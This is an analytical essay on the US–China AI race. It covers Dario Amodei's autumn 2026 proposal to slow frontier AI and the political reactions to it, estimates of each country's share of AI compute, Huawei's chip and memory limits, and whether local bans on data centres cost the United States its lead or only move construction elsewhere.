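Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which similarly warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. These arguments are based on incentives, and no government has yet attacked a data centre for this reason. But they imply that a very large American lead, if China feared it,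 would bring dangers that a small one wouldn't.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. On 12 September he called for a slowdown, because the faster pace of research and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind.

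Amodei called his proposal "pacing the frontier". Companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that this didn't mean halting the training of models. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators the same access as its employees. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

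Amodei argued that the companies could slow down without giving up the American lead. His condition, as Bauschard summarises it, was that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

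Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, answered with the race argument. He told CNN the next day that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development, according to Murphy (2026) in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He also urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", according to Phifer (2026) in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. On 15 September he told reporters that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. He added that the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

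Johnson argued against something Amodei hadn't proposed, and neither man was discussing data centre construction. They did disagree about self-regulation. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that slows down alone may let a less careful one win, which is a good reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would last. Karpf also objects to self-regulation, arguing that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

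Others called the slowdown itself a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, shared Trump's view that the winner in AI wins everything. China's Foreign Ministry, however, called Amodei's warnings about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi quotes, said that the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The reaction is a bad sign for a stag hunt, in which each side has to trust the other to hold back. Amodei had made that trust harder by asking for restraint and tighter export controls in the same essay.

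Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. With a lead of about six months, America could not delay that long and stay ahead if China kept going at full speed. But the lead might last longer than six months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in America would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If Chinese progress fell to half its usual pace while American developers stood still, for example, a six-month lead would last a year. Lengthening the lead by building more data centres would be expensive, because each extra month takes more compute than the last.

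On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait and had delayed its next large training run by six weeks.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, all with wide uncertainty, of how long these steps would delay advances in AI. The 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.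 The delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Anthropic's voluntary steps would therefore use up little of the American lead, while the proposed law could use up much of it if China didn't slow down too.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows. The post therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to reach a deal with China. If no deal can be reached, it recommends that American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing the race. That fallback depends on being ahead, so even someone who wants a pause has a reason to value the lead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the companies ahead are willing to use it to proceed more cautiously, and Johnson would leave that decision to them.

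## Is China about to overtake the United States in compute?

The United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to the most recent estimates. But China is adding power plants much faster and has large plans for data centres. The rival premise holds for compute only if China could use that power and those data centres to take the lead once the United States stopped building.

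### How analysts estimate each country's share

Nobody has a full count of either country's AI chips, so analysts work from indirect evidence. Pilz and colleagues made an early estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by adding up the performance of the AI supercomputers (large clusters of AI chips) they could find in each country. In their data, China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and fell to about 15% by March 2025. They couldn't tell whether the 2022 peak was real, because their coverage was low. China is especially hard to cover. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working from Epoch AI's data, included only verified Chinese systems and called the result a lower bound.

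Newer estimates mostly track AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a count that combines customs records with domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI also did a separate count by owner, which included the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers had bought, and found that China's share was shrinking. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a much higher figure from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His figure is for computing capacity in general, which presumably includes ordinary servers used for email and banking.

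| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| AI chips, by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% |
| AI chips since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing capacity in general (Wu) | September 2026 | 46% | 21% |

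The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to the newest chip count. The China analyst Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

Smuggled chips could change these ratios but not reverse them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the number smuggled were 1.6 million, China would have nearly 3 million in total, and a 10% share would become about 15%.

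A chip's location also doesn't determine who benefits from it. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. Some of the capacity counted as American therefore helps Chinese developers win users.

### Chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, so its output is a reasonable guide to what the country can make for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Even the best Ascend chip, the 950, does roughly half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

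Memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. A fast chip sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so the leading AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

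Better chip designs are unlikely to close the gap before 2030. American rules keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own until after 2030. Until then, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, but its CloudMatrix 384 system, which joins 384 chips, draws nearly four times the power of a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware.

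Chinese developers also have trouble with Huawei's software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and use them only for running models. That order is equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s and would take about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

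Huawei is less far behind in chips for running models. That work often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data than on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950DT, if it costs about $20,000, may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. Huawei is therefore a more serious competitor in the race for markets than in the race to train the best model, although it can't make nearly enough chips for either.

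Smuggled American chips fill part of the shortage. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the likely routes of restricted Nvidia chips, which include purchases by Chinese universities and re-export through Southeast Asia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is suspiciously large, though trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips over the same two years, which is within Epoch AI's range.

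These routes may be closing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rental and distillation in November 2026. If they succeed, China will have to rely on Huawei just as Huawei's supply of foreign memory runs out.

### Electricity

China has an advantage in electricity. According to the figures behind OpenAI's "electron gap", it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Many American developers wait years for a grid connection. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's electricity advantage could help it narrow the gap in AI. China's latest energy plan explicitly provides for data centres, and *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) considers whether they could use up surplus renewable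 power.

China has far more new power than its chips can use. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the company's entire chip output for 2026 would need around 1.8 gigawatts, less than half a per cent of the generating capacity that China added in 2024. Cheap power makes inefficient systems such as CloudMatrix easier to tolerate, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips.

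The same calculation gives a very different result for the United States. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output went to American sites as efficient as the New Carlisle campus (640 per megawatt), those sites would need about 26 gigawatts. The newest chips need less power for the same work, but even half that figure would equal a quarter of the power capacity America added in 2024. America is therefore short of power partly because it has so many chips. China already has the power, so more chips from Huawei or abroad would quickly raise its compute.

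Data centres' total electricity use is a poor measure of the race for the same reason. ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts it at 140 terawatt-hours in China and 184 to 231 in the United States in 2024. China's data centres therefore used at least 60% as much electricity as America's, with perhaps a fifth of the AI compute.

### Construction time and money

China grants construction permits quickly, but its data centres don't necessarily go up faster than American ones. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date the start of land clearing at the Horinger campus to October 2023 and the opening of its first AI building to June 2025. Three AI buildings were operating by August 2026. The campus's buildings take about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, about as long as a gigawatt-scale site takes in America. Huawei may have paced the work to match its supply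 of chips, so Horinger doesn't show how fast China could build with more chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

American companies also spend far more. Estimates of the largest ones' 2026 investment range from $650 billion, in a Brookings article, to $760 billion, depending on when the estimate was made and which companies it includes. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to spend $53 billion over three years. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. They therefore have much less income to reinvest in chips. But access to advanced chips may limit Chinese companies more than money does. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money,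 according to TIME.

### The $295 billion programme

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend around two trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The government would pay mainly with long-term bonds and state investment funds. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the plan was still in early discussions and did not include spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Work on the power grid could bring the total to five trillion yuan.

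The report alarmed some Americans, but the $295 billion figure wasn't new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces it to January 2025, when Chinese officials projected about two trillion yuan of investment in data infrastructure over five years. Trivium China calls the sum "peanuts", since it comes to roughly $60 billion a year.

Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the programme's $295 billion would buy 3.7 million H100-equivalents over five years, while Nvidia will ship about six times as many in 2026 alone. Chips will get cheaper, and Chinese private firms will add their own, but neither will close a gap that large. If 80% of the programme's chips must be Chinese, Huawei's memory shortage will limit the programme more than its budget does.

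China could meet the forecast that Chambliss and Conrad cited, and double its data centre capacity by 2030, without overtaking the United States. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, and American data centres' electricity use is on course to grow at least that fast. Wu expects China's share of the world's computing capacity to reach 30% by 2030, well below America's present 46%.

Some Chinese capacity is also idle. Only about 76% of the racks in the development zone around Horinger are reportedly in use. This is what one would expect in a country with more data centre space than chips to fill it, though it isn't proof of waste, because operators everywhere fill their buildings gradually.

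### How soon China could draw level

China's compute would have to grow 4.2-fold a year to match America's in four years. This assumes that America starts with seven times as much and multiplies its compute by 2.6 a year, the latest growth rate for raw computing capacity (2.6 times the fourth root of 7 is about 4.2). If America starts with nine times as much, China's would have to grow 4.5-fold a year. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, its output will hardly grow between 2026 and 2028.

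Advocates would say that this assumes America keeps building, which is what they are asking for. A fairer test is to suppose that it stops. At the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and America about 14 million. Adding 72% of Nvidia's output for 2026 brings America to about 31 million, while Huawei's production and some smuggled chips bring China to perhaps 3.5 million. If America then added no compute and China added 2 million H100-equivalents a year, China would need about 14 years to catch up. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Huawei, the company's output reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and China would pass America in about 2031 if America had stopped adding compute.

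This calculation is crude because it leaves out chips from other makers, rented chips and old chips that owners retire. A freeze on compute is also far harsher than a moratorium on construction, which would let owners put new chips into existing buildings. Still, the result is clear enough to show that America could lose its lead in compute if a total halt lasted for years, but not if it lasted only one.

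China's best chance of overtaking sooner is probably to concentrate its chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, much less than the national advantage, because several American companies share the country's chips. If Beijing gave most of China's chips to a single developer, that company might match an American rival's training run even if the national totals stayed the same. American companies could respond by moving chips from paying customers to training.

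The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain construction in the United States while China mobilises. This is a better premise for the race-to-build argument than the claim that China is about to win. On this view, the outcome depends mainly on how much American construction these constraints prevent and for how long.

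### What Beijing wants AI for

Pooling chips for one giant training run would make most sense if Beijing wanted to build superintelligence first. There is some evidence that it wants to lead in AI. According to a commentary from King's College London, Beijing adopted a plan in 2017 to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and a new state fund worth around $138 billion invests in AI, chips and quantum computing. Bloomberg linked the data centre programme to an ambition to surpass the United States. But a country could claim to lead the world in AI through its factories and exports, without building superintelligence.

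The view that official policy aims at wide use has more support. The planned network would connect scattered sites by 2028 so that hospitals, transport systems and city governments could use more AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on things other than raw capability. In testimony to a House committee, Chan listed scientific research, education and government services among China's goals for AI, along with military and security uses. DeepSeek's plan to use its Huawei chips only for running models fits this pattern.

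The policy may partly reflect what China can do with the chips it has. If China could buy or make many more, its leaders might decide to compete at the frontier. Its present aims are therefore some reason to doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, but a weak basis for predicting what it will do in 2030.

### American chip sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the Trump administration has loosened the rules. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume some sales, and on 8 December it announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

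EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on licensing records that a House committee released in November. The US government approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies.

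Most of these chips may never have reached China. The records, dated 11 May, list them as approved but not shipped, and Nvidia has said it stopped shipping the H200 despite holding some licences. Beijing has also held chips back. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

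Critics object that a government can't consistently allow chip sales to its rival and tell a town that its zoning code endangers the country's lead. The objection is strong given the amount of compute involved. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the H200s approved for sale to China would roughly equal Huawei's whole output for 2026. They would have added more than 40% to the compute China had at the end of 2025 if all of them had been delivered. Limits on data centres would have had to remove about 30% of all American compute to change the ratio between the two countries by as much. Anthropic has warned that an authoritarian victory could come "on the back of American compute".

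The administration replies that it allows the sales only under conditions. Exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that the Chinese buyers have screening procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January that controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". The H200 is about a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and the approvals covered only about a quarter of what companies had asked to sell. SemiAnalysis reports that when chip sales resumed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said the United States needed to allow them so that China would resume shipping materials essential to American supply chains.

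The first condition protects the number of chips America has, but not the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Lutnick's reason is better, since American manufacturers also need Chinese minerals and magnets, but it treats compute as something to trade against other national interests. A town does much the same when it weighs compute against its water supply or electricity bills. The inconsistency suggests that the administration doesn't regard every loss of relative compute as intolerable, though it doesn't prove that limits on data centres are harmless.

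### The missile gap

American politicians have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, many believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Official forecasts had allowed for hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

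The missile gap is only partly comparable to AI. Poor intelligence sustained belief in the gap, whereas published estimates already put America far ahead in compute, so implying that China is about to overtake it goes against the available evidence. Unlike the missile-gap estimates, which overstated Soviet strength, these probably understate China's compute, because counts of Chinese chips tend to miss some. Parts of the Chinese challenge are also well documented, including its new power plants and AI models that are only about six months behind.

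## Would limits shrink national capacity or move it?

A developer who runs into a limit can cancel the project, wait, build elsewhere in the country or build abroad. Whether the capacity premise holds depends on how often developers choose each option.

### What becomes of blocked projects

Some developers give up. In July 2026 the data centre operator QTS dropped its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and abandoned a planned 2,100-acre complex next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, according to *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2026). But QTS rents its buildings to other companies, which may well have found space elsewhere.

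Waiting can take years, as it has for Project Jupiter, a 2,500-megawatt campus in New Mexico. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces its troubles through public filings. The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants and asked to cap each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at just under 250 tons a year; stricter permit rules begin at 250. The state's environment department found the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. It received about 7,155 comments and postponed its decision. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these also need gas, and New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that customers would get the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there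 until 2029.

Relocation is harder to see because developers often do it quietly. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that large companies hold land in several places and drop many sites for their own reasons. When they expect to lose a vote, they increasingly withdraw first, so that other counties can't cite the rejection. Then they try a county more likely to approve the project, redesign it or pick land that needs fewer approvals. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) checked an early list of blocked projects and found several large ones that local groups hadn't opposed. In one case, the company had withdrawn its proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

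Professor Aldrich, quoted in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, goes further: "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." That is too strong as a general rule, given cases like Project Jupiter, and no good figure exists for the share of blocked projects that companies later build elsewhere. The published totals record what happened at each site but don't show whether the customer moved to another. Outsiders have difficulty tracing such moves because developers are secretive about who will use a data centre.

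Opposition also sometimes fails to stop a project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

### How much opposition has stopped

Three organisations publish national totals. One of them, Data Center Watch, is a project of the company 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, gave separate figures of $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, but more recent summaries, such as *Q1 2026* (2026), give only the sum. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the projects Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 made up more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking in that period.

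Heatmap Pro, a market data service, surveys officials, regulatory filings and local news, and counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) calls the dollar total a likely undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. About half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives the service's 2025 estimate in gigawatts, which is more useful here than dollars.

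The third organisation is Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. According to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), Relae includes projects of at least 100 megawatts, or ones that developers described as serving AI, and leaves out those that failed for other reasons, such as trouble with the grid. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) report its latest count.

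| Source of the estimate | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, in Fortune | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 projects, $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, in Gizmodo | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 projects, at least 4.7 gigawatts |
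| Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | At least $260 billion |
| Relae, in Gutierrez | January 2024–May 2026 | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 projects, $137–172 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson and McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |

Cancellation totals differ a lot between sources. Heatmap Pro counts about $130 billion of cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, twice Relae's figure. The Guardian counted 26 cancellations in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. Heatmap Pro found fewer than that in all of 2025. But Heatmap Pro and Relae both show cancellations rising fast.

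The $260 billion is the total that developers planned to spend on the cancelled projects over many years. The largest technology companies are expected to spend $800 billion or more in 2026 alone, but they may have had no part in those projects. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that opposition has removed a third of the boom.

Figures in gigawatts would settle the matter, but few developers announce them. Stargate's plan works out at $50 billion a gigawatt, and at that price Heatmap Pro's total of $260 billion would buy about 5 gigawatts. In Relae's data, 15 of the 46 projects disclosed their size, which came to 8.2 gigawatts. If the other 31 were as large on average, all 46 would come to about 25 gigawatts, at only about $6 billion a gigawatt, presumably because many announcements leave out the chips. At that price, Heatmap Pro's total would buy about 40 gigawatts. That is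 probably too high, since developers with big projects have more reason to advertise their size, but the range of 5 to 40 gigawatts shows that the dollar totals are a poor measure of compute.

### How many of these projects were real

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be delayed. As much as 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction in February, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

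Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, call such claims a misreading of press releases. In the six months to June, their forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and their forecast for rented data centres changed by less than 5%. They think most cancelled projects had no equipment on order, no agreement with the grid and often no financing. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, with the first 300 megawatts due to open in 2026. Its website has little except a contact button, and satellite images show no construction.

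SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to disparage free ones, but its customers would notice if it were badly wrong. The larger problem is that its evidence is about 2026. Most projects that counties reject this year would have opened in 2028 or later, so a steady forecast for December 2026 can't show that local opposition is harmless. The analysts answer that developers have proposed far more for those later years than anyone could build. Requests for large grid connections in the United States now exceed 1,000 gigawatts. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) projects that data centres will need 167 gigawatts by 2030, about a sixth of that amount.

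Many moratoriums are in places of little interest to the industry. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its legislature voted for a statewide pause, and four Indiana counties that adopted moratoriums had no data centres. But cancellations also happen where the industry wants to build. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, accounts for 11 of the 46 cancelled projects in Relae's count, Indiana for seven and Texas for five. Counting bans therefore exaggerates the effect of opposition where few developers want to build, and misses some of it in Virginia, where a single rezoning vote can end a very large project.

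### Which input is scarcest

The scarcest input roughly determines how much new capacity a country can add:

new capacity = min(sites, power, equipment, chips, finance)

with each input measured by the gigawatts it could support. Suppose that in some year developers could get permits for 18 gigawatts, power for 15 and enough of everything else for 20. They would build 15. A set of bans that removed 2 gigawatts of permits would change nothing. Bans that removed 5 would leave permits for 13, and cost the country 2 gigawatts.

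Power seems to be the scarcest input in much of the United States. John Ketchum, who heads the utility company NextEra, told analysts in April that connecting a large customer takes five to seven years in some areas, according to S&P Global. Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. If a developer can keep its place in the queue during a local moratorium of 6 to 12 months, the moratorium may add no delay because the two waits overlap.

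Equipment is nearly as slow to obtain. Several of the major manufacturers of grid equipment have sold their output for the next three or four years, and one small part used in large transformers takes three to five years to arrive. Developers who generate their own power need gas turbines, which also have lead times of several years. Project Jupiter's application said the model of turbine would depend on "availability for purchase". When equipment is the constraint, a cancelled project hardly affects total national capacity, because the manufacturer gives the project's place in the queue, if it had one, to the next buyer.

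If the scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory or advanced chip packaging, a ban on data centres in Indiana only changes which building the same chips go into. Towns have no influence over the supply of either. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Most advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join a processor to its stacks of memory, takes place in Taiwan.

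A new developer without a customer lacks the ready funding that Amazon or Google has. Suppliers of on-site power systems commonly require deposits of 10% to 15%, and a long pause can deter lenders. Moratoriums therefore do the most damage to the weakest developers, whose projects were already the least likely to open.

The inputs aren't fully independent, though, which helps the race-to-build argument. A site with a grid connection is much more valuable than an empty field, so a ban there removes power as well as land. Residents also fight the gas plants and pipelines that developers use to avoid the queue for a grid connection. At Project Jupiter, the shortage of power and the opposition were largely the same problem.

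### Turning lost capacity into lost time

The formula for the lag between two countries, lag = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*), also gives the delay caused by a limit. A country that loses 10% of its compute has 0.9 of what it would have had, so *k* is 1/0.9, or 1.11. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the loss delays the country by 0.105 / 1.504 = 0.07 years, or about 26 days.

That growth rate applies to the largest training runs. Total computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the same loss causes a delay of 40 days. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective capacity grows 7.8-fold a year and the delay falls to 19 days. The table gives the delay for other losses.

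| Loss of compute | Growth of 4.5× a year | Growth of 2.6× a year | Growth of 7.8× a year (2.6× compute, 3× algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 20 | 9 |
| 10% | 26 | 40 | 19 |
| 25% | 70 | 110 | 51 |
| All growth for one year | 365 | 365 | 170 |

A one-year freeze on all growth would set the country back a year, whatever the growth rate. The last column shows a delay of less than half a year because researchers would keep improving algorithms during the freeze. That delay would still erase most of America's roughly six-month lead over Chinese models. A moratorium on construction would cause a shorter delay, since companies could still put new chips into existing buildings.

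If the 2026 cancellations that Heatmap Pro counted came to 5 gigawatts and nobody replaced that capacity, the United States would have 3% less than the projected 167 gigawatts in 2030, a delay of 12 days at the 2.6-fold rate. If they came to 40 gigawatts, the loss would be 24% and the delay about three and a half months, or seven weeks if half of the 40 gigawatts were rebuilt elsewhere in the country. The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, because so many other projects are waiting for the same power and equipment. A smaller forecast of demand would raise all three delays, and BloombergNEF's, as Gizmodo reports it, is only 106 gigawatts by 2035.

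A limit with a small average effect can still cause a large loss to one company. Project Jupiter is 1.5% of the projected national total, worth about six days by the same method, but it is a quarter of the 10 gigawatts planned for Stargate. If the campus was meant for training a frontier model in 2027, a two-year wait could hurt OpenAI badly unless it can move the work to another site.

### New York and Texas

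In May 2026, two months before New York paused permits for large data centres, the state's interconnection queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of such projects, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). More than 8 gigawatts had joined in 2025. If every project in the queue were real and none were ever built, in New York or elsewhere, the country would lose about 7% of the 167 gigawatts, which amounts to a delay of four weeks.

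Most queued projects are never built. Developers apply in several places for the same data centre, and some apply before they have land or a customer. Of the 410 gigawatts of requests that Texas was assessing in April, Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 as phantom demand. If New York's queue had the same proportion, about 3 gigawatts would be real, and losing all of it would set the country back a week. The state's order lasts for up to a year, so most of that capacity should return.

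Texas is a more serious case because it is one of the first places a developer turned away from New York would look. By August, requests to connect to the grid there had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Texas has never used more than about 85 gigawatts at once. On 3 August the governor ordered an audit of the requests, and the grid operator then stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on (ERCOT, 2026).

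Refusing to power a data centre can affect compute sooner than refusing to zone one, because the building may already be finished and full of chips. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, aims to finish auditing about 300 proposals by 10 December, according to Utility Dive, so a building that was ready in August may wait four months or a little more. The state's regulator also let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Removing some proposals could speed up the rest. Speculative requests slowed after Texas began to require proof of control over the land and a study fee of at least $100,000.

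### Many small limits

Defenders of preemption can accept all this and still reply that small limits add up. Relocation stops working if county after county bans data centres. A town's residents also put up with the noise and the power lines, while 340 million people share whatever the country gains from an AI lead. It is therefore sensible for a town to ignore the race, but if every town does so, the country could lose something that most towns value.

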